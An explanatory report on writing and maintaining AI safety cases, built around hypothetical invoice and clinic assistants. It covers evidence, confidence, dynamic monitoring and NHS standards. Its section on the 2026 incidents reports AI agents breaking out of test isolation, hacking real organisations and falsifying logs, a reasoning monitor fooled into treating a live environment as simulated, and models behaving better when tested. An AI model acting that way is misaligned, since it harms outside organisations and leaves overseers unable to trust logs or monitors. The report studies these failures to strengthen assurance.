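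To estimate the first of these rates, the team needs a system it knows is unsafe. The invoice company could plant a weakness in a copy of its assistant and ask the attackers to find it without telling them where it is. If they don't find it, their failure to break the real assistant is only weak evidence that it is safe.

User trials and field data can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. For this reason, the ARIA programme at NIST, the American standards agency, combines model testing and attacks with field testing by human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Events in the field can also lead developers to revise conclusions they drew from tests. After disclosures about incidents involving its models, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Field data is most useful when the team decides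 in advance which measurements would count against a claim.

Outside evaluation mainly protects against wishful thinking. For example, Anthropic cites tests by METR, an independent evaluator, to support its judgement that a new model poses a low risk of automating AI research. For companies that use a supplier's model, the supplier's published results are a kind of outside evidence, but they seldom cover the products those companies make.

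Lee and colleagues list five qualities to look for in evidence: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. If the clinic company's own engineer tested an older version of the model last spring using invented messages, that test would be weak on at least independence, recency and representativeness.

### Minimum sets of evidence

A low-harm claim needs little evidence. Suppose the invoice company claims that the assistant misspells fewer than 1 in 20 payment references, an error that a bookkeeper can correct in a minute. The company needs a test in which the assistant makes no errors on 59 fresh invoices, or one error on 93. It also needs a quick check that users can correct the reference, and a named person who receives complaints. Paying experts to attack the assistant would waste money, because nobody gains from a misspelt reference.

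A high-harm claim needs evidence of several kinds, because each has a weakness that another can cover. For the clinic company's claim that at most 1 in 1,000 messages ends in a dangerous failure, a reasonable minimum is:

- a design limit wherever one is possible, such as withholding permission to send replies, which a reviewer has confirmed;
- a separate test for each grave hazard, on real messages that nobody used while building the assistant, with enough trials for the rate the company claims;
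- an attack by someone skilled who did not build the assistant, including a search for planted weaknesses;
- a trial in which clinicians work at their normal pace on dummy records, some with dangerous drafts planted among them;
- a staged release, in which people review the replies that patients receive and the clinics stop using the assistant if failures exceed a set limit;
- a check of the raw results by someone outside the company.

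The company can collect its largest sample at the release stage. To test the overall claim before release, it would need at least 2,995 messages with no dangerous failures, which would take 75 sessions to judge if a clinician can judge 40 messages in a session. A six-person company might reasonably test the grave hazards separately first, then test the overall claim in the pilot, which produces 6,000 messages a quarter. Until it has those results, it should say that the overall claim is provisional, and the clinics should check every reply more carefully than they will later.

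If the worst credible harm is a disaster, a staged release cannot supply the missing evidence, because even one failure would be unacceptable. The developer then has to rely on design limits, test attacks by the best people it can find, and an argument with wide safety margins.

### Confidence in the whole case

A safety case combines many pieces of evidence, and a decision-maker will want to know how confident to be in its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends checking the logic before estimating any probabilities. If the main claim could be false even when all the supporting claims are true, no amount of evidence for the supporting claims can establish it. A checker can look for circular reasoning and for words whose meaning changes between the supporting claims and the main claim. For instance, "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, might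 have a stricter definition in the main claim than in the tests.

The next step is to look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why part of the case might be wrong. The writers can start by imagining that the case has failed and asking what most likely caused the failure. Other people should then search too, first inside the organisation and then outside it. In the paper's example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. Until someone has investigated a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim.

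It makes sense to put numbers on what remains only after that. The paper tries this on the seven-day limit for detecting a new kind of cyberattack and taking the model offline. It assigns illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to three lower claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. It also assigns confidences to four premises about whether the evidence and reasoning support those claims. Multiplying all seven figures gives a confidence of about 0.2. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gives the lowest confidence that the figures allow. Here the result is below zero, so the paper rounds it up to 0.

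For an overall confidence of 95%, each of the seven premises would need about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. These premises cover only a small part of one safety case, and a full case would have many more. According to the paper, developers probably can't reach such figures when the premises concern future events.

A single number can mislead in several ways. For instance, the premises may share a cause of failure, as in the invoice example. One overstretched team might be responsible for detecting an attack, revising the case and shutting the model down, and could fail at all three.

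The calculation also penalises thoroughness. Suppose one writer states a premise with a confidence of 0.90. A second writer breaks the same premise into three explicit parts and gives each a confidence of 0.95, so their product is about 0.86. The second case scores lower, although its reader can see exactly what to check. A company that rewards high scores will encourage its staff to leave assumptions out.

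A confidence figure also means nothing without its claim. Being 95% confident that at most 1 in 100 emergency messages goes wrong is a much weaker assurance than being 95% confident that at most 1 in 10,000 does. The 95% in a statistical limit is also different from the team's confidence in a claim, because the statistical figure holds only if the test cases resemble real use. A team that doubts this should be less confident than the test result alone would suggest.

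The paper experiments with using several language models as a panel of experts to make confidence estimates easier to reproduce. An outsider could then repeat the exercise, but models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so a reproducible estimate could still be wrong. Buhl and colleagues still list measuring confidence as an open problem for frontier AI.

The numbers are more useful for comparing premises than for deciding whether to release a system. For that decision, the clinic company could give its clinics a one-page table with a row for each main premise, showing the evidence, the failure rate it rules out and any remaining doubts. The row for emergency messages might read "299 past messages from five clinics, no failures; rules out a rate above 1%; nobody has tested messages written by a relative on the patient's behalf." A doctor who knows how often relatives write in can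 judge whether that gap matters.

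## Keeping a safety case valid as models and uses change

A safety case describes a system as it was when its writers finished it. The clinic company's test on 299 past emergency messages, which found no failures, covered one version of a hosted model under one set of instructions. If the provider replaces the model, the result will still be true of the old version, but it will no longer support a claim about the assistant the clinics are using.

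The system's surroundings can also change, for instance when a clinic starts treating children or a fraudster publishes a new trick. Sometimes only people's knowledge changes. For example, researchers may discover that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, which weakens the support for the safety claim.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a slower process called *practical drift*. Staff relax a protection slightly to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and they relax it again. The paper's example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. To fit in more traffic in good weather, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centre line before the system intervenes. As long as no aircraft leaves the runway, nobody sees the safety margin shrinking. The clinics would drift in the same way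 if a busy nurse went from reading 40 drafts in a session to 50, and then to 60.

Frontier developers face an added problem because they are trying to make their models more capable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument relies on the model being bad at stealth or at understanding its own situation. As with hacking skills, some of these abilities also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve abilities that the argument assumes are weak. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to justify how long it will stay valid and to explain what model behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

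### Linking each claim to what it depends on

A small company can keep track of all this in a spreadsheet with a row for each claim. Four rows for the clinic assistant might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Version tested | Assumptions | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1. The assistant cannot send a reply | Review of the account's permissions | Software 1.4 | Nobody changes the permissions | Lead engineer | After 12 months |
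| C2. The assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies | 299 past messages, no failures | Software 1.4, March model | The provider still runs the March model; new messages resemble the old ones | Lead engineer | After 6 months |
| C3. Clinicians catch at least 9 in 10 dangerous drafts | Trial with 29 planted drafts, all caught | Software 1.4, March model | Nobody reads more than 40 drafts in a session | Each clinic's medical lead | After 3 months |
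| C4. The software fetches the right patient's record | Code review and 3,000 automatic look-ups | Software 1.4 | No two patients share a number | Lead engineer | After 12 months |

When something changes, the company searches the table for it. If the provider replaces the March model, C2 and C3 lose their support. C3 is affected because the new model might make mistakes that are harder to spot. The main claim relies on both, so it also loses its support until the company has new evidence. C1 and C4 do not depend on the model, so the company does not need to review them again.

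Without these links, somebody would have to reread the whole case after every change, which is tedious for a company with a ten-page case and nearly impossible for some larger organisations. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Lee and colleagues also recommend timestamps and links to earlier versions, which would let an auditor see what the company knew when it approved a release.

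The expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. To choose one, the company can ask how long the claim could be false before anyone found out, and how much harm would build up in that time. C3 has the shortest life in the table because reading habits drift without anyone deciding to change them. A developer can also use a safety margin to set the date. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below one, the developer can assume that models developed before the next regular tests will also stay below the dangerous level. This works only if capabilities grow no faster between tests than the developer expected.

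### The 2026 incidents

The assumptions column deserves as much attention as the evidence, because many claims can rest on the same assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

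Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment built by an outside partner had left them connected.

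Anyone who had written a safety case for tests like these might have made the following claims, all of which depend on isolation.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The tests cannot harm outsiders | Models broke into real systems in both sets of incidents |
| Testers can safely switch off the protections that released models have | Anthropic's models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, while connected to the internet |
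| Each result measures what one agent can do | OpenAI's agents pooled their work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone |
| The logs show what each agent did | Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale |

If there is a 1-in-20 chance that the isolation fails, there may be a 1-in-20 chance that all four of these claims fail together, even though they concern different subjects and might have four different owners. The fourth failure is especially awkward because investigators need the logs to find out about the other three.

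The explanation of an incident can also turn out to be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also reported that audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A developer that had only corrected the configuration in July would have had to reopen its safety case in September, because its claims about the models' behaviour had also lost support.

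The new assessment also weakened a claim about monitoring. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. These monitors would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Better isolation would not have prevented every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions. In that test, the false premise was about how the model would behave.

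Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A developer should therefore treat the isolation of those environments as a claim with its own evidence, owner and expiry date. Before each test, an engineer can confirm that the test machines cannot reach outside systems. The developer also needs a claim about what happens if the isolation fails, such as how soon someone would notice and shut the test down.

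An organisation can take months to notice that a safety claim is false. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. During those seven months, a claim that the tests were isolated would have been false without anyone at the company knowing. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

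### Dynamic safety cases and performance indicators

A *dynamic safety case* is connected to live measurements of the system so that its owners learn sooner when a claim has failed. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to advanced AI models. Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as combining checkable arguments, safety performance indicators and partly automatic revision.

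The first step is to write the argument so that a computer can check parts of it. For C2, the clinic company could store the conditions "the model in use is the March model" and "the evidence is less than six months old". A short program could test both every night. It could also confirm that each claim has evidence and an owner. A person would still have to judge whether the 299 old messages resemble this week's.

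The second step is to attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims. The term comes from aviation, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires these indicators. In the standard, an indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. How smoothly a car takes corners is useful to know, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. Denney and Pai add the exposure, the period or number of uses over which to measure. Their example for the self-steering aircraft is at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations.

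An indicator like that is *lagging*, because it counts harm or failures that have already happened. A *leading* indicator gives earlier warning. For example, the clinics could track the share of sessions in which a clinician reads more than 40 drafts, which would reveal practical drift before a dangerous draft got through.

In the third step, software marks the affected claim and every claim that relies on it when an indicator crosses its threshold. People then decide whether to gather new evidence, weaken the claim or change the system.

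Lee and colleagues report that Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a safety case template about cyberattacks. A template can show how the parts fit together, but not whether the indicators would catch a real problem in time, how many false alarms they would raise, or whether busy staff would act on them.

The clinic company can estimate the false-alarm rate itself. Its main claim allows at most six dangerous failures in the clinics' 6,000 messages a quarter. Suppose the indicator trips at seven, and reviewers find every failure. If the true rate is half the limit, the company expects three failures, and the Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) gives about a 3% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is twice the limit, the indicator fails to trip only about 5% of the time. However, the company might wait three months to find out that the rate is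 too high.

A weekly indicator is faster but noisier. The clinics handle about 460 messages a week. If the indicator trips at two failures in a week, a system with a failure rate of half the limit sets it off about once a year. If the failure rate suddenly rises to ten times the limit, the indicator trips in the first week about 94% of the time. The company can sensibly use both indicators, the weekly one to catch sudden breakdowns and the quarterly one to test the claim.

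A safety claim can fail even while its indicator stays within its threshold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. For example, the clinics' count would stay at zero if the reviewers stopped reading carefully. Ratiu and colleagues therefore also propose indicators for the indicators. The clinic company could slip a known dangerous reply into the reviewers' pile each week and see whether they flag it.

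Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, went further and used an indicator to update a confidence figure automatically. They give each claim a belief *b*, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* good observations and *s* bad ones,

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

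Their example is software that detects traffic cones. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so *b* is about 0.956. They then ran it in a driving simulator and looked at ten video frames at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the software missed at least half of the nearby cones.

One bad frame in ten gives the indicator a disbelief of 1/12. Adding the ten frames to the earlier counts alone would hardly have changed belief in the claim. Herd and Heinemann's rule also shifts belief to disbelief in proportion to the indicator's disbelief, so a single bad frame immediately removes about a twelfth of the belief in the claim. Clean frames restore it slowly. In the simulation, belief dropped when the software missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, then gradually recovered.

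This works well as an alarm because a violation deserves attention even after thousands of successes. But the penalty is a design choice, so the resulting figure is no longer an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the last, which is doubtful when a car is driving past the same row of cones. A simulator supplies the position of every cone, whereas the clinics have to pay people to find out which replies were dangerous.

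Other tools are also at an early stage. Denney and Pai describe a preliminary version of their approach in AdvoCATE, a program for building safety cases. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of actions, separates detecting a problem, adapting the system, and deciding whether the changed system can keep its old safety claim. It finds little direct evidence that anyone can automate that decision for systems that keep changing. For now, an organisation should automate the detection of problems and have people decide whether the safety claim still holds.

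### Using language models to draft and check

Keeping a safety case current involves a lot of clerical work, and several research groups have tried using language models for some of it. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on this for NASA, eight of which tested the idea. Some tests asked a model questions about notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or objections that people had already written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in such tests were older than the models, so the models may have been trained on them. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown that the tools work.

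Yu and colleagues had four models review safety cases and similar documents from health care, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put them in the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real faults, but they also reported others that did not exist and made comments too general to be useful. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

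Human experts often disagree about what counts as a good objection, which makes improvement hard to measure. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a program trained to grade objections that language models produce, and reports that its grades are more consistent than people's. But consistent grades can still be wrong, so this does not settle which objections matter.

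Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects the burden of proof to reverse. An organisation should justify using AI for this work today, but in future it may have to justify not using it. Graydon and Lehman worry that a tool that produces a finished-looking argument may tempt people to skip the thinking, which is the hard part of a safety case. Bloomfield also acknowledges that people sometimes write good cases because they had to struggle with them.

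That worry applies much more to drafting than to checking. A useless objection from a model wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, and a good one could prevent an accident. But when a model writes the argument, its mistakes become part of the case and someone has to find them. A small company can therefore ask a model to look for flaws in its safety case, while its own staff write the argument and decide which objections are sound. The company can first test the model by planting faults in a copy of the case, such as a test result from the wrong version, and counting how many the model finds.

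Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they had little choice but to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They listed this among the limitations of their investigation. A company that uses a model to check its safety case should also list that as a limitation.

### Review triggers and the smallest adequate response

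Each *review trigger*, a change or event that the organisation has named in advance, should reopen only the part of the safety case it affects. Reopening the whole case each time would take too much work. One round of the outside review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about four person-months in total. A company that faced that much work after every change would soon stop updating its product, or start signing safety cases without reading them.

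| Trigger | What to reopen | Smallest adequate response |
|---|---|---|
| New upstream version | Claims with evidence from the old version | Stay on the old version if possible, repeat the tests for grave hazards, then release in stages |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The same claims, plus any about refusals or missing abilities | Also test behaviour that the training was not meant to change |
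| New tool or permission | The hazard log, and claims that relied on the system not having it | Analyse the new hazards and limit the tool in a way that a reviewer can confirm |
| New user group | Claims that assume who the users are | Keep the group out until a test on its own cases is complete |
| Indicator over its limit | The linked claim and those above it | Check the measurement the same day; if it is right, switch to the fallback and look for the cause |
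| Incident | The failed claim and every claim that shares its assumptions | Stop the affected function, keep the logs, look for similar cases and correct the argument |
| Newly published attack | Claims about safeguards | Try the attack and a few variations; restrict the system if any succeed |

Triggers can occur together. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards during training because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, then one of its upcoming models, might reach the company's Critical level for cyber capability. Either would have been enough to reopen a claim about containment. According to Fortune, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and in mid-August was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs.

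Some triggers for reviewing a safety case come from outside the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends collecting operators' feedback and news of relevant regulations, as well as monitoring the system. Someone has to be responsible for reading the feedback and the news.

An organisation can also agree in advance how it will handle routine changes. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains how this works for medical devices. When the manufacturer first applies for approval, it describes the changes it plans and how it will make and monitor them. It can then retrain the device on more data without a new approval, as long as it follows the plan. The clinic company could make a similar agreement with its clinics about new versions of the hosted model.

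Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the March model in 60 days. The company's response might go as follows:

1. The lead engineer searches the table and finds C2 and C3. The engineer also checks whether the new model has any new functions, such as reading images, that could create hazards. It has none that the company will switch on.
2. The new model drafts replies to the 299 past emergency messages. Clinicians judge them, which takes eight sessions at 40 drafts a session. If there are no failures, C2 holds for the new model.
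3. Clinicians at each clinic work through a pile of ordinary drafts with 29 dangerous ones hidden among them, all typical of the new model's mistakes. If a clinic's staff catch every one, that rules out a catch rate below 90% there, because (0.9)²⁹ is just under 0.05.
4. For a week, the new model drafts replies to live messages without anyone using them. The engineer looks for missing drafts and long delays, which the test on old messages would not reveal.
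5. One clinic switches over. Reviewers read every reply, and two dangerous failures in a week send the clinic back to the March model.
6. The medical leads accept the remaining risk, the second clinic switches, and the engineer enters the new version and expiry dates in the table.

If the new model fails on one of the 299 messages and the company adjusts the assistant, it needs to retest with fresh messages, as in the original test. Trying several models on the same test is also risky, because if five models each miss 1% of emergencies and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will pass.

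With only a week's notice, the company could not finish these steps in time. It would have to withhold the drafts and have clinicians write every reply until the tests were complete, so the clinics need enough staff to do that. How much notice the company gets depends on its contract with its provider.

The provider might also change the model without telling anyone. To catch this, the company can send the model the same 50 invented messages every night and record which ones it treats as urgent. The wording of the replies will vary even when the model stays the same, but if five of the 50 decisions change at once, the engineer should assume that the model has changed and that C2 and C3 no longer hold.

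## Small companies that build on another company's model

The clinic company can detect a change in its hosted model but cannot prevent one, and it has only the provider's account of how the model was trained and tested. A small company in this position gets part of its evidence from its supplier and produces the rest itself. English health care shows how this can work, because two national standards call for safety cases, one from the makers of health software and the other from the organisations that use it.

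### What the company can borrow

A provider's documents are most useful for choosing a model and finding hazards.

| From the provider | What the clinic company can do with it | What the company still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Compare models; add known weaknesses, such as a tendency to agree with the user, to the hazard log | Whether those weaknesses affect replies to patients |
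| Test results | Rule out models that know too little medicine | How the model does with the company's instructions and real messages |
| Usage policy and limits | Check that the provider allows medical use; find the longest message the model accepts | What its own software does with a longer message |
| Incident and outage notices | Look for the same fault in its own product; estimate how often the model is unavailable | Whether there are faults the provider has not found or announced |

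The company should note the model version and settings that each document covers. Providers sometimes test a model without the filters that customers get, or with more computing time per answer than a small company would pay for.

Suppose the provider reports that the version of the model the company uses answered 95% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. An exam question lists the relevant symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, but a patient might mention chest pain in the last line of a message about a prescription, and the company's software might have cut that line off. The exam score is a good reason to try the model, but it is almost no help in estimating how many emergencies the assistant will miss. A company should never rely on the provider's evidence alone to support a claim about a hazard that could kill someone.

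### What it must show itself, and what it cannot know

Only the company can produce evidence about its instructions to the model, the records its software fetches, the patients who write in and the clinicians who check the drafts. The clinicians' check may be less effective than the company assumes. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. Operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests, and in a Danish study the system was better at recognising them. Yet operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly, which nobody could have predicted by testing the system alone. The study did not investigate why. False alarms may have made the operators distrust the system, or the operators may already have been so good that the alerts could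 add little.

The company cannot see the model's training data, so it cannot be sure that the model was not trained on a published test. It also cannot check whether the provider has told customers about every fault. It should list these unknowns in the safety case and work out which claims would still hold in the worst plausible case for each. For example, if the provider secretly replaced the model, the claim that the assistant cannot send a reply would still hold, but the claim about missed emergencies would not.

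People disagree about who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses to the British regulator of medicines and medical devices. Some respondents would hold the health professional liable, and others the organisation that deploys the system or the manufacturer. One industry organisation proposed dividing responsibility according to "who controls what". That is a sensible way to divide the claims in a safety case, whatever the courts decide about liability. The provider controls the model, the company controls the software around it, and the clinic controls how much time its staff have to read drafts. For any claim about something it does not control, the company needs a written promise from whoever does.

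### Contract terms that make borrowed evidence usable

An academic who responded to the MHRA complained that vendors are not transparent enough for buyers to assess risks and benefits properly. A contract can fix part of this problem. The clinic company should ask its provider for six things:

| Term | What to ask for | Why the safety case needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A named version that the provider will not alter, available for at least a year | Test results cover only the version tested |
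| Notice of changes | At least 60 days' warning before the provider retires the version or changes its filters or default settings | The company needs time to repeat its tests |
| Incident reports | Word within days of the provider discovering a relevant fault, with enough detail to reproduce it | The company has to check its own product for the fault |
| Version records | The exact version on every response | The company can trace a bad draft to the model that wrote it |
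| Permission to share | The right to show the provider's documents to clinics and reviewers in confidence | Reviewers cannot judge evidence they are not allowed to see |
| Patients' data | No training on patients' messages, and a date for deleting them | The company has to answer for private information it passes on |

An incident clause cannot make a provider report an incident it has not yet identified, and Anthropic took seven months to identify one of its 2026 incidents. A small company should not treat a lack of incident reports from its provider as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

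A company of six people cannot usually negotiate with a large model provider, but it can compare several providers' standard terms before it builds anything and favour one that offers a fixed version and a long notice period. It could also use an open-weight model to avoid the problem, though it would then have to maintain and secure the model itself. If neither option works, the clinics have to be able to manage without the assistant at short notice.

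The company's promises to its own customers should match its contract with the provider. If the provider gives 60 days' notice of a new version, the company cannot honestly promise the clinics 90.

### Two safety cases for one product

England's National Health Service (NHS) has one safety standard for manufacturers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy them, DCB0160. The manufacturer writes one safety case and can reuse it for every customer, but each customer has to write its own for the product in its particular setting. The clinic company's pilot therefore needs three safety cases, one from the company and one from each of the two clinics.

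The maker produces three main documents. The *clinical risk management plan* explains how the maker will manage clinical risk and who is responsible. The *hazard log* must record each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with timestamps or version control, according to *Clinical Safety*, NHS England's requirements for suppliers. The *clinical safety case report* summarises the argument and evidence that the product is acceptably safe.

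Both standards also require a *clinical safety officer*, who reviews the risks and signs off the product as safe to use. The officer must currently be a registered health or care professional, such as a nurse, doctor or social worker, so the clinic company's lead engineer could not do the job, even with a thorough understanding of the hazards.

According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the maker must give its case report to the deploying organisation. It must also tell that organisation about any *transferred risk controls*, which are safety measures it relies on the customer to carry out. In the clinic example, one such control is that nobody reads more than 40 drafts in a session. If a clinic has too few staff to keep to that limit, the company's case does not hold there. The company should therefore have each clinic confirm in writing that it can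 carry out every transferred control.

Under this arrangement, the clinics have better evidence about the assistant than the company has about the model. The standards entitle the clinics to the company's safety case, but they cover makers of health IT, so they don't entitle the company to a safety case from a provider of general-purpose models.

The company also needs to find out whether its assistant counts as a medical device, because the assistant drafts advice about medicines. If it does, the company must also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers keep their risk files private as long as they disclose the remaining risks. DCB0129 applies to a software medical device only if it is part of a health IT system, which is probably true of an assistant that reads patients' records. When both standards apply, the AI and Digital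 Regulations Service advises companies to reuse work done for one in the other, but to check for gaps.

### The standards in 2026

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before companies built products on large language models. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reports that NHS England began a review in December 2024. Public comments close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until NHS England publishes revised standards, makers and clinics have to work with the 2018 versions.

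NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI. The review included 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and many participants wanted them to depend on a product's risk. NHS England also asked the public whether experienced people without a clinical registration should be able to become safety officers, and how its guidance could help smaller companies.

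Health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the two standards, which is a weaker legal duty than the word "mandatory" suggests. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require full compliance and to bind IT suppliers directly. For now, the pressure on suppliers to comply comes mainly from their customers. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that NHS organisations will check their compliance before using a product.

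The 2018 standards also assume that software always gives the same output for the same input. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes addressing this by using techniques that show which parts of the input influenced an output, and recording the results in the hazard log and safety case report. The paper illustrates the idea only with a simulated sepsis warning system. Some of the techniques need access to the model's internals, which the clinic company does not have, but the company can still record how often the assistant gives different advice on the same message.

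Separate reforms are under way for medical devices. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* describes the commission's recommendation that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages. The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). If the clinic assistant is a medical device, the company may eventually have to plan its release around those stages.

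### How many NHS products have the paperwork

NHS organisations often do not check. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information law to ask 239 NHS organisations which safety cases they held for their digital tools. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave the number of tools they used, a total of 14,747 deployments. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of the tools had both safety cases. The figures for all deployments with usable data were:

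| Safety cases held | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Only the maker's (DCB0129) | 8.7% |
| Only the deploying organisation's (DCB0160) | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question.

The study counts deployments, so a product that ten hospitals use counts ten times. That makes sense for DCB0160, which requires a separate assessment for each hospital, but it does not show what share of products lack a safety case. The figures cover all digital tools and do not separate out AI. They also leave out general practices and social care, where the standards apply too.

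The organisations reported their own figures and interpreted the question very differently. Some hospital trusts listed three tools, another listed 1,115, and one organisation counted only its five core record systems. An organisation that lists every tool it owns will probably find more that lack paperwork, so careful record-keeping can make its compliance look worse.

Oskrochi and colleagues measured whether organisations held documents. They did not assess the quality of the documents or measure harm to patients. A supplier might have written a good safety case that a hospital never requested, and a hospital might hold a worthless one copied from a template. The study's estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no safety case assumes that the rate among 8,536 deployments applies to all 14,747.

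A council of NHS safety officers argued that old systems with years of trouble-free use probably pose less risk. Such a record is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed any trouble. In reply to the council, Oskrochi and colleagues give examples of faults that went undiscovered or uncorrected for years. An error in QRISK2, a calculator of patients' heart risk, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women.

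In 2026, the same researchers went further and warned that the NHS's plan to expand digital care "risks propagating patient harm at an unprecedented scale" (reported in Healthcare in Europe, *“From bricks to clicks”?*, 2026). This is a forecast, and the missing documents alone are not enough to estimate how much harm to expect.

Weak enforcement is the best-supported explanation for the missing paperwork. No central body monitors compliance. One organisation told the researchers it did not ask suppliers for their DCB0129 documents when buying software, because suppliers should provide them by default, and it kept no record of whether they did. Another had started its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. NHS England's focus groups also called the existing compliance mechanisms insufficient. But nobody has compared these organisations with similar ones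 under stricter enforcement, so it is unclear how much stricter enforcement would help.

Staff time probably matters too, though the study did not measure it. If a DCB0160 case takes six working days, which is only a guess, a hospital trust with the average 107 deployments would need about 640 days, or three people's work for a year, before any updates. Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for every tool, including one with 50 tools. But eight of the 13 were boards that plan and fund local care, which typically use a handful of tools.

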